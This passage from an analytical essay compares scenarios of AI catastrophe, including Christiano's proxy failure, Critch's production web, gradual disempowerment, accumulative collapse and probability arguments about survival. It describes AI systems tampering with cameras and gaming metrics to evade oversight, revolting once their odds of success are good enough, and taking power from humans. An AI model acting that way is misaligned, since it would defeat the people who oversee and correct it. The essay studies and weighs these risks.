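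Unlike the sudden route, Part II doesn't require any system to jump ahead in capability, because AI systems already run much of the economy and the armed forces when they stop cooperating. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives a similar account of what he considers the single most likely catastrophe. Before anything bad happens, AI systems are running factories, writing most code and making most trades, and they would fight any war.

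In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording hid how violent the end might be, so that readers came away thinking the story had no robot armies. Christiano agreed that he had communicated the final outcome of Part II badly. He defended Part I, where he thought developers could probably train AI systems to avoid obvious harms such as killing people. They could do this, for example, by rewarding actions predicted to lead to videos that people would rate as acceptable, though the videos would still look fine while people were losing control.

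Shulman pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere described how an AI might tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that tampering would usually pass through intermediate stages that a weaker AI could recognise, so people could prevent it for quite a long time. His median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to fail narrowly, having already dealt with the most obvious dangers.

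Shulman still doubted that the world of Part I could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, unless they had lost the power to do so, in which case they would go on to lose nearly everything. Another commenter answered that a slightly misaligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so the plan would work only if people could check its solutions.

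I find Shulman's objection strong against Part I as a permanent state, but Part I could still describe a transition. Christiano accepted that this transition could be short, which means that a "gradual" failure could take only a few years. He expected a robot takeover to follow soon, perhaps within about a year, because AI progress would be so fast by then.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story with a different cause in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means involving several powerful actors. In his story, companies adopt software that can do managers' jobs, and firms that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another, until mines, factories, builders and power companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. Consumers receive many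 cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up instead of companies abandoning them, but the ending is the same each time. He calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to continue even if someone interferes with one participant, and that it doesn't matter much who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going. Competition keeps the production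 web going, so aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not be enough to stop it.

In another, faster version, a company releases free software for automated bargaining. By day 150, organisations built with it have made deals with almost every major company, and in the second year they start covering the Earth's surface with factories.

Christiano attributed the problem to how people train AI systems, while Critch emphasised competition among the companies that use them. In the discussion that followed, Christiano objected that the machines in Critch's story were plainly misaligned. He argued that an aligned chief executive would warn the board, and that aligned machines able to keep factories supplied would work just as hard to secure food and oxygen. Christiano also thought that people who spent more than their competitors would lose their share of wealth very slowly. He estimated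 that someone who saved 95 per cent of their income while the average was 99 per cent would lose only about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to 30 per cent, which strengthens his point.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, each board tells its automated chief executive to check in less often, because check-ins slow the company down. Every board would prefer all companies to be more careful, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Small losses compound, so a system that kept 99.99 per cent of its alignment through each of a million steps would have almost none left. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting towards the owner's death is a central example of misalignment.

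The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what people should do. Christiano wanted researchers to work on aligning each system with its user, and Critch wanted more of them to work on agreements between competitors. Shulman sided with Christiano, arguing that a handful of governments could force a slowdown and that aligned AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch put the chance of extinction because competition erodes human control at 10 per cent or more, compared with about 3 per cent at most for a takeover by a single power.

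If Christiano and Shulman are right, the production web belongs to the proxy route, with competition making misalignment worse. Critch emphasizes competition instead of misalignment, which puts the production web closer to the disempowerment route.

### Would people fix the early failures?

A critique posted in December 2019 raised three objections to Part I. The first was that people generally try a new tool on too many problems, notice where it works badly and stop using it there. The critic's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving many optimisation problems. He later used it to plan his own meals, and the computed diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next one included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig gave up and chose a sensible diet himself.

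One reply was that Dantzig could ignore the computer's advice, while a modern AI system may act before anyone examines its plan. Its mistakes may also be less obvious than a recommendation of 500 gallons of vinegar. Another reply was that Part I applies only when AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, and history has no close precedent for that.

The critic's second objection was that machine learning was already widely used, yet there was no sign of Part I happening. Defenders answered that AI still had a very small economic effect. One cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks had learned to change people's views so that their clicks became easier to predict. If Russell is right, this was an early case of a proxy going wrong, but people noticed and discussed it. The critic reasonably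 asked for a date or a level of capability at which the problem should become visible, and neither reply gave one.

The critic also asked why Christiano had singled out ease of measurement. Machine learning in 2019 was bad at understanding causes and at tasks with little data, and either weakness could also be the basis for a disaster story. A defender expected progress to remove these other weaknesses, but thought the problem most likely to remain was getting AI systems to do what people mean instead of what they measure. Christiano made a more modest claim when the researcher Tobias Baumann raised a similar point. He agreed that advanced AI need not be best at easily measured goals, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

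The strength of the proxy route depends heavily on how well people respond to early failures. Donald Hobson, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, imagined an AI that controls traffic lights and makes people drive in circles so that they do not count as stuck in traffic, and another that is told to reduce crime and makes the forms for reporting it longer. He thought people would soon notice both tricks. A system that learns by trial and error would have to get caught many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and people would trust it less each time. He therefore expected the remaining harm to be no worse than that of modern capitalism.

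This argument is convincing for systems that can learn only from their own mistakes. It is weaker for a system that can predict which tricks people will notice, since it can avoid those from the start. Rohin Shah pointed out that people's understanding may improve too, because they can use AI to help them reason. In the earlier example, the auditors would get better tools as k rises.

Neth considers a simple rule for dealing with a failing proxy: stop when things get worse, find a better proxy and start again. To follow this rule, people must be able to tell whether things are getting worse, even if they cannot say by how much, and they must be able to switch the system off. In Part I they gradually lose the first ability, and in Part II they lose the second. Both losses are easier to imagine if stopping would put them at a disadvantage, as it would a company or country whose rivals carried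 on.

Christiano's later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a society that handles AI more competently than he expects, but alignment is also harder and the outcome worse than he expects. He placed the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of these points. In his view, then, competent people can still fail, but only if the technical problem is harder than he thinks it probably is.

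## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

On the proxy route, AI systems pursue the wrong goals, and competition makes it hard for people to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, if this competition continued, people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI systems mostly did what their owners wanted, because economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people.

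People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because a company that needs workers has to pay them, and a government that needs tax revenue has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than voting or boycotts. It is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

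"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But it argues that even the worst governments needed people to run them, and that they eventually collapsed if they could not support basic human needs. If AI could replace people at almost everything, that limit would disappear.

### The economy

Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers have money mainly because someone needs their work.

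Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do the sums and decide which ones are worth doing, which would leave displaced workers with few other tasks to move to.

Firms would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers must also follow rules on wages, safety and social security for people but not for software. Some people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so firms would find fewer skilled workers and automate sooner. In a simplified model inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be weak evidence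 that workers were safe.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormous.

A relative loss can turn into an absolute one when something important is in fixed supply. Suppose people have a total income of 100, AI-run businesses have none, and everyone spends a tenth of their income on land. People spend 10 and get all the land. Later, people's income doubles to 200, but the businesses receive 9,800. The businesses spend 980 on land and people spend 20, so people get only 2 per cent of the land. Even if people spent their whole income on land, they would get only about 17 per cent.

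This example assumes that the businesses spend their money on their own operations rather than on what their human owners want. Critics of the disempowerment route mostly reject that assumption.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, values, practices, art and media. Some ideas spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, no idea could survive without people. A movement that ruins its followers tends to lose out to healthier rivals, which has limited how harmful a successful idea can be.

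AI systems could weaken that limit by creating ideas, passing them on and choosing which ones to repeat. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted, partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily.

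Automated trial and error could also produce addictive entertainment or persuasive conspiracy theories faster than people learn to resist them. Societies took years to become wary of spam and online propaganda, and they might have much less time to adapt to the next danger.

Human culture could still flourish in such a world. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences. Yet these cultures have little influence over the countries around them.

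### The state

Governments have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and people with no other options can revolt. AI could generate the tax revenue, staff the security forces and detect protests before they grow. It could also write and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow without its help.

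The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from outside sources such as oil revenue. Its citizens have less reason to take part in politics because they pay little tax, and its government can use the outside income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would depend on its citizens even less.

The comparison with oil states supports only a tendency, since Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it kept taxing its citizens. The comparison also understates the danger in one respect, because even an oil state needs human police, soldiers and clerks, and AI might replace them too.

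### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between systems such as the economy and the state can spread harm as well as correct it. A healthy state might regulate a harmful economy, and voters might correct a bad government. But the tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes.

Attempts to protect people in one system can make them more vulnerable in another. Suppose wages disappear, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the government for that income, and the government no longer needs their taxes. It therefore has fewer practical reasons to respect the elections and courts on which their safety now depends.

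If countries that restricted AI to preserve their citizens' influence fell behind, the states with the most powerful economies could be those whose people had the least control.

Mutual reinforcement could also work in people's favour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the argument, asks why three systems that start out serving people would not help keep one another that way. Feedback alone doesn't determine the direction of change, so the pessimistic answer has to be that AI weakens all three systems at about the same time, leaving none strong enough to rescue the others.

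### Why aligning each system may not be enough

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, illustrates how people could lose control to AI systems that follow their directions. In one example, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, but the share price plummets because the AI had a much better strategy. In another, government officials don't understand the AI systems running public services well enough to change them. The board and the officials still have the legal right to decide, but using it has become too costly or too difficult.

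It also matters whom the AI systems serve. In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit considers the AI systems of the United States government. If they serve the state as an institution, the people nominally in charge may end up approving decisions they no longer really make. If they serve the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. In both cases, the systems are aligned with someone or something, but most people lose influence.

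Kulveit says in the same reply that by "aligned" he means roughly that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees that a system would solve the problem if it did what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection. The claim that alignment is not enough therefore applies to the modest kind of alignment that developers usually aim for.

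The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects gradual disempowerment by default, even if developers solve alignment and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

### Collapse instead of irrelevance

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow catastrophe that needs no takeover. It contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

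Her example, the "perfect storm", is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Surveillance has destroyed people's trust in their governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

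In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Governments cannot organise a joint response because people no longer agree on what is true or whom to trust, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of these failures would have ended civilisation on its own, but together they may leave it unable to recover.

The hypothesis depends on damage outpacing repair. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and collapses when a shock exceeds the points it has left. If AI-related problems remove 10 points a year and people restore 8, resilience falls to 30 after 35 years, and a shock of 40 causes collapse. If people restore all 10 points each year, the society survives the same shock.

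*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts Kasirzadeh's idea and that of Kulveit and colleagues in one category, gradual loss of control. It defines the category by accumulated disruptions and a final trigger, but in its main example people lose their jobs to AI and cannot afford to live. This obscures an important difference between Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which institutions stop working, and the account by Kulveit and colleagues, in which institutions may work extremely well but have little reason to serve people. An accumulative collapse is therefore best treated as a separate route, even though it is also gradual and involves no takeover.

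Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, a regional outbreak that went on to disrupt economies everywhere. Interconnection is a reason a collapse might be global, but not a reason it would be permanent. The world recovered from the pandemic, and in her scenario she says much more about how systems fail than about what would stop survivors from rebuilding.

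### Would aligned AI warn people?

Shulman's reply to Critch, that aligned advisers would warn governments in time, applies here too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most important governments, so they could fairly easily agree to keep their power. Disempowerment would also take years, so people could study the problem as it developed and use millions of AI systems to help solve it.

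Kulveit doubts that the people at the top have this much control even now. Leaders often serve the institutions they run, because they would lose their positions if they stopped. As an example of power that is only formal, he points out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the money is spent.

Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind. This makes the monarchy a poor model for a gradual, peaceful loss of influence, though it still shows that rulers can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

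In another discussion, Kulveit joked about asking a wise and law-abiding AI for help. The AI confirms that people are losing power and that the government needs massive reform, but says it cannot advise anyone on destabilising the government because that would be illegal. It offers some mental health advice instead. The joke illustrates how training that makes an AI system safe for an institution to use may also make it unwilling to help people change the institution.

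People could also hear a clear warning and ignore it. One defender of Kulveit and colleagues conceded that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Another suggested that some leaders would knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI systems take over afterwards. If enough leaders did, their rivals would have to make similar bargains to keep up.

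These replies show that good advice might not be enough, but not that nearly everyone with power would reject it. The case is strongest where acting on a warning would mean immediately losing to a competitor, and weaker where a few governments could agree to slow down.

### Who would own the machines?

The critic also argues that people need not become poor when their wages disappear. Humans would still own AI-run businesses and receive the profits, which they could have AI systems invest. If AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them little to save. Governments could tax whatever remained.

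Kulveit answers that ownership depends on the state enforcing property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still work, but in a world without wages, a single confiscation could ruin them permanently. Kulveit and colleagues also point to England's landed aristocracy as a warning, since it began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

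But the entrepreneurs were people too, so this example shows only that wealth can move from one group of people to another. The critic similarly concludes that the argument as a whole gives good reasons to expect extreme inequality, but much weaker reasons to expect that even the richest and most powerful people will lose control.

Kulveit's best reply is that having the most money doesn't guarantee control over what one wants, because culture influences people's desires. He points out that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can influence what a billionaire believes. AI systems might similarly persuade wealthy owners to give up power. The critic responds that people would own those AI systems too. That ownership may offer little protection, however, if the owners make money by producing whatever holds people's attention.

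### How likely is it, and would it be bad?

The critic accepts that everyone could lose power even if developers solved alignment. But he guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Critch is far more worried. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance, in addition to other AI risks, that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. He placed most of this probability between 2030 and 2040. Neither his number nor the critic's comes from a model or a record of similar events. They also measure slightly different things, because only the critic's assumes that alignment is solved.

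The critic's estimate also leaves out worlds in which a small elite keeps its power. He finds it much more convincing that AI could gradually disempower most people while those who own capital and control AI remain in charge. If this were permanent and left almost everyone else at the elite's mercy, it could well count as a drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It would also fit the disempowerment route, since institutions would have stopped serving most people because they no longer needed them. The estimate therefore strongly challenges the claim that everyone will lose power, but it challenges the disempowerment route as a whole much less.

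The critic tried to construct the best version of the argument and found it more persuasive than he had expected. In this version, around 20 leading AI companies compete, people prefer AI systems that flatter them, and they use new ideologies to excuse the loss of control. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI systems that take more than 99 per cent of the value for their own purposes. The story is coherent, but such systems are clearly misaligned, even if they never seek power. It is therefore closer to Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* than to a world in which developers have solved alignment.

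Handing decisions to AI might also be good for people. The critic describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks that refusing to let well-aligned AI take over important decisions could be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours also says that some forms of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with happy people living in a society run by benevolent AI systems.

Whether relying on AI means losing control depends largely on whether people can take back the decisions they hand over. A patient who follows a doctor's advice has not lost control, because they can find another doctor. Kulveit and colleagues are sometimes too quick to treat heavy reliance on AI as a sign of disempowerment in itself. Their argument is stronger when it concerns reversibility. If institutions no longer depend on people, a formal right to take back control may be worth little in practice.

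### Would people fight back?

People sometimes act against their immediate incentives, as a commenter pointed out under Kulveit's *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, which discusses how readers respond to his argument. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) develops this into a broader criticism of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh. He argues that their scenarios include feedback that makes problems worse but none that would slow or reverse them. People in these scenarios watch their society fail without organising any serious opposition.

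Jedlička thinks history makes that unlikely. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He expects AI to produce new political conflicts, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has displaced. Many of those displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for instance, protects workers more strongly than the United States does, so the same technology need not disempower people everywhere.

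The expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", meaning a break in politics and society large enough to change how AI develops. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it frightened people into preventing that outcome.

Part of this criticism is overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and protest. But they mostly explain why these responses would fail and say little about when they would succeed. In the resilience example, Jedlička's point is that people might restore more than 8 points a year once they noticed the damage.

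His historical examples are only partly reassuring. The Luddites and the Swing rioters resisted fiercely, but he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Conflict could also increase the danger if governments responded by automating their police and armies. General strikes would lose their power as people came to do less of the work, so resistance is most likely to succeed early, when the harm may still be hard to see.

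Jedlička accepts that events could follow these scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that some futures may still end in disempowerment. His argument is a good reason to give less probability to a smooth, unopposed decline, but it doesn't establish how to divide the probability taken from that outcome between good outcomes and violent ones.

### Which premises the routes share

The table lists what each route needs in its standard form.

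| Premise | Sudden route | Proxy route | Disempowerment route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system, or a few, jumps ahead of the rest | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems have goals their developers did not intend | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems seize power | Yes | In some versions | No |
| AI does much of society's work before people lose control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Competition discourages people from slowing down | Helpful, not essential | Yes | Yes |
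| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | No | No | Yes |

All three routes also assume that AI will become better than people at most things that matter, and that people will be unable to regain control once they lose it.

The disempowerment scenario doesn't depend on the most disputed technical premises, but that doesn't automatically make it more likely than the others, because it depends on political and economic premises that are just as open to dispute. Laws, habits and moral beliefs would have to fail to protect people whose work nobody needs, and those who still have power would have to be unable or unwilling to stop the process.

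The most distinctive premise also matters for the proxy route. One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observed that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. Another added that badly misaligned governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, perhaps partly because they depend on them. If AI removes that dependence, people will have less protection against both misaligned systems and indifferent institutions.

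## The view that many routes make the case stronger

The three routes rest on different premises, so refuting one does not refute the others. Many defenders of the case for AI existential risk regard this as a strength. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2018) responds to critics who found one doubtful premise in a scenario like Bostrom's and dismissed the whole analysis. Sotala agreed that many details in such scenarios could turn out wrong. But he argued that the risk might not depend on those details, because "A or B or C could happen" (*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, 2018), and any one of them could be disastrous.

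### Finding substitutes for a doubtful premise

Sotala looks for alternatives to the steps in the classic takeover story. That story requires the AI to become superintelligent, but Sotala argues that it would need only the abilities a takeover requires, such as manipulating people, breaking into computers or designing biological weapons, and could be poor at everything else. This weakens the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity.

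In the classic story, the AI also has to escape from its developers. They might instead release it because they want to make money, because they are confident it is safe, because they think confining it is wrong, or because they are dying and desperate. The AI could also stay officially confined while giving a company such good advice that nobody dares to ignore it.

The AI may also revolt before it is sure of winning. In the earlier example, a system that gained 10 from cooperating and 40 from a successful revolt would revolt once its chance of success exceeded 25 per cent. If a rival AI is likely to strike first, cooperation may be worth only 2, and the system would then revolt at any chance above 5 per cent. Sotala imagines many weak AI systems revolting in desperation and doing enormous damage before people contain them.

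All these substitutes support the same half of the argument. Sotala divides most arguments for AI risk into a claim that AI could become capable of great harm and a claim that its values might lead it to cause that harm. His chapter adds alternative ways for AI to become that capable and leaves the claim about values aside. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of becoming capable enough, and a capable AI has a 20 per cent chance of having harmful values, the risk is 10 per cent. If new alternatives raise the chance of sufficient capability to 90 per cent, the risk rises to 18 per cent, but further alternatives cannot raise it above 20 per cent.

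Sotala also sets a lower threshold for disaster, including any AI powerful enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which he defines as one that might kill ten million people or more. Such a catastrophe could weaken institutions so much that the next out-of-control AI did even more damage, but that is an extra step in the argument. Some of his scenarios therefore add more to the risk of catastrophe than to the risk of existential catastrophe.

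In 2019 Wei Dai published a much broader list of 26 sources of AI risk, which had grown to 35 by August 2021. It includes a race that leaves too little time for safety research, a misplaced minus sign in an AI's goals, and philosophical mistakes in an AI's design. Dai wanted to emphasise that the risk was disjunctive, but admitted that some items were causes or subcategories of others. Poor global coordination, for example, is one cause of having too little time for safety. Dai also suspected that Christiano's influence-seeking systems were a combination of two other items. Anyone who estimated a probability for each item and added them up would count many catastrophes more than once.

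The routes in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) also overlap, because an AI could gain power gradually and later find a way to make itself far more powerful. A more recent list, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), covers misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, and a shift towards authoritarian countries. It adds a "hot mess" in which many factors combine, and tentatively rates this as the most likely explanation if AI turns out badly. The essay also warns that a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Restricting access to powerful models, for example, may stop a terrorist but also concentrates power. Extra routes can therefore raise the total risk without strengthening the case for any particular policy.

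### When survival needs many things to go right

Soares made a bolder argument in 2022. People kept telling him that the disaster he expected would require a long series of unlikely steps. He answered that survival was the unlikely outcome, because it required, among other things, good technical work, good decisions inside the teams building AI, and good coordination between countries. He put the chance of ruin from misalignment alone above 90 per cent within the lifetimes of people alive today.

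If survival has five independent requirements, each with an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is about 33 per cent. The five-step route to catastrophe in the earlier example had the same probability.

But the requirements are probably not independent, because a society that can meet one is more likely to meet the others. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that society is competent and meets each requirement with a probability of 95 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance that it is incompetent and meets each with a probability of 35 per cent. Each requirement still has an 80 per cent chance of being met, but the chance of meeting all five rises to 58 per cent, nearly twice the figure for independent requirements. With 20 requirements, the chance of meeting them all is more than 20 times the figure for independent ones.

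| Number of requirements | Chance of meeting all, if independent | Chance of meeting all, if they depend on competence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 11% | 45% |
| 20 | 1% | 27% |

Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated. He says listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He is so pessimistic because he thinks this chance is small. One of his reasons is the American government's response to COVID-19, which he says included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought.

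His judgement about competence matters far more than the length of his list. If the chance of a competent society in the example falls from 75 to 10 per cent, the chance of meeting all five requirements falls from 58 to 8 per cent, which is close to Soares's own estimate. He said the discovery that would most undermine his view is that humanity was rapidly becoming much more competent about AI than about everything else.

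One reader objected that Soares had left out a premise, because an early misaligned AI might try to defeat humanity and fail. Another compared his argument with a list of reasons why a perpetual motion machine might break down. We can be confident that nobody will build such a machine because physics rules out every design, including those nobody has imagined, and not because of the list. No comparable law guarantees that AI will end badly, so this reader thought a probability above 50 per cent was defensible but one above 90 per cent needed better support.

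### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that someone can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which described six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance of the nomination, which he went on to win.

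Yudkowsky objects to the method behind the estimate, though one surprising result doesn't prove that the estimate itself was unreasonable. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be higher. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100 per cent, and they forget that there may be ways to reach the end without passing through every stage.

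Defenders of the case for AI risk often use this warning against critics who multiply the steps of a takeover scenario. It applies equally to a long list of requirements for survival. A society that has met four difficult requirements is more capable than we first assumed, and so more likely to meet the fifth. Someone who considers ten requirements separately may hesitate to call any of them 98 per cent likely, even if some are. Meeting one requirement may also make another unnecessary. Soares himself says that a good enough technical solution might reduce the need for global coordination.

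### When catastrophe needs every safeguard to fail

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that have such a reason (oversight). AI would destroy humanity only if all four safeguards failed.

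The three philosophers consider the next few thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. They exclude a future in which AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives, so their figures omit some possible outcomes of the disempowerment route.

To calculate the risk, they multiply the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that a ban fails given no plateau, and so on. They illustrate this with several imaginary forecasters.

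| Forecaster | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Disagreements compound quickly. The strong optimist gives each safeguard nine times the pessimist's chance of working, but the pessimist thinks destruction 6,561 times as likely. Someone who gives each safeguard between 5 and 25 per cent could reach any answer from 32 to 81 per cent. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24 per cent, which is an arithmetical slip.)

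Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They present this as a conclusion that only strong optimists could avoid, but anyone who gives each safeguard more than about a 53 per cent chance of working ends up below 5 per cent. A 60 per cent chance for each gives a risk of 2.6 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance gives 0.8 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a risk above 90 per cent, like the one Soares defends, requires each safeguard to have less than a 3 per cent chance of working.

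The conclusion therefore depends on the reasons for doubting each safeguard. A technical plateau looks doubtful because companies are putting so much money and talent into AI, and even after a plateau, millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and controlled weapons. A ban would need a worldwide agreement that every country would be tempted to break. Companies will train AI systems to help them beat competitors, which gives those systems goals that conflict with some people's interests. If an AI were indifferent to humanity and left for space, its developers would build a more useful one.

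Oversight has to work for a very long time. If it has a constant 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. If the yearly risk halved every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety would improve so steadily, because each new capability could exceed what existing protections can handle for a while.

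The safeguards may also fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that people would probably use AI to oversee AI. If alignment had failed, many of these automated overseers would be unreliable as well. If this halved the moderate optimist's figure for oversight to 25 per cent, the risk would rise from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues' formula already allows for this, since it uses the probability that oversight works after alignment has failed, but that condition is easy to forget when choosing the number.

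One safeguard can even weaken another. Grossi imagines that people try to ban advanced AI and fail. Research funding disappears in the meantime, so people understand powerful AI less well when it arrives. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, safety technology saves a small city from an AI in 2030. Without a disaster to frighten them, governments do not ban further development, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

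A more basic difficulty is that the list of safeguards may be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, describes a world with many rival superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, that stop one another from taking control. Humanity survives even though people do not oversee these systems in any ordinary sense. Leaving out ways to survive makes the risk look too high, while leaving out ways to fail makes it look too low. Dung therefore suggests treating the estimate from survival stories as a ceiling on the risk and the estimate from catastrophe stories as a floor. If the floor is above the ceiling, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

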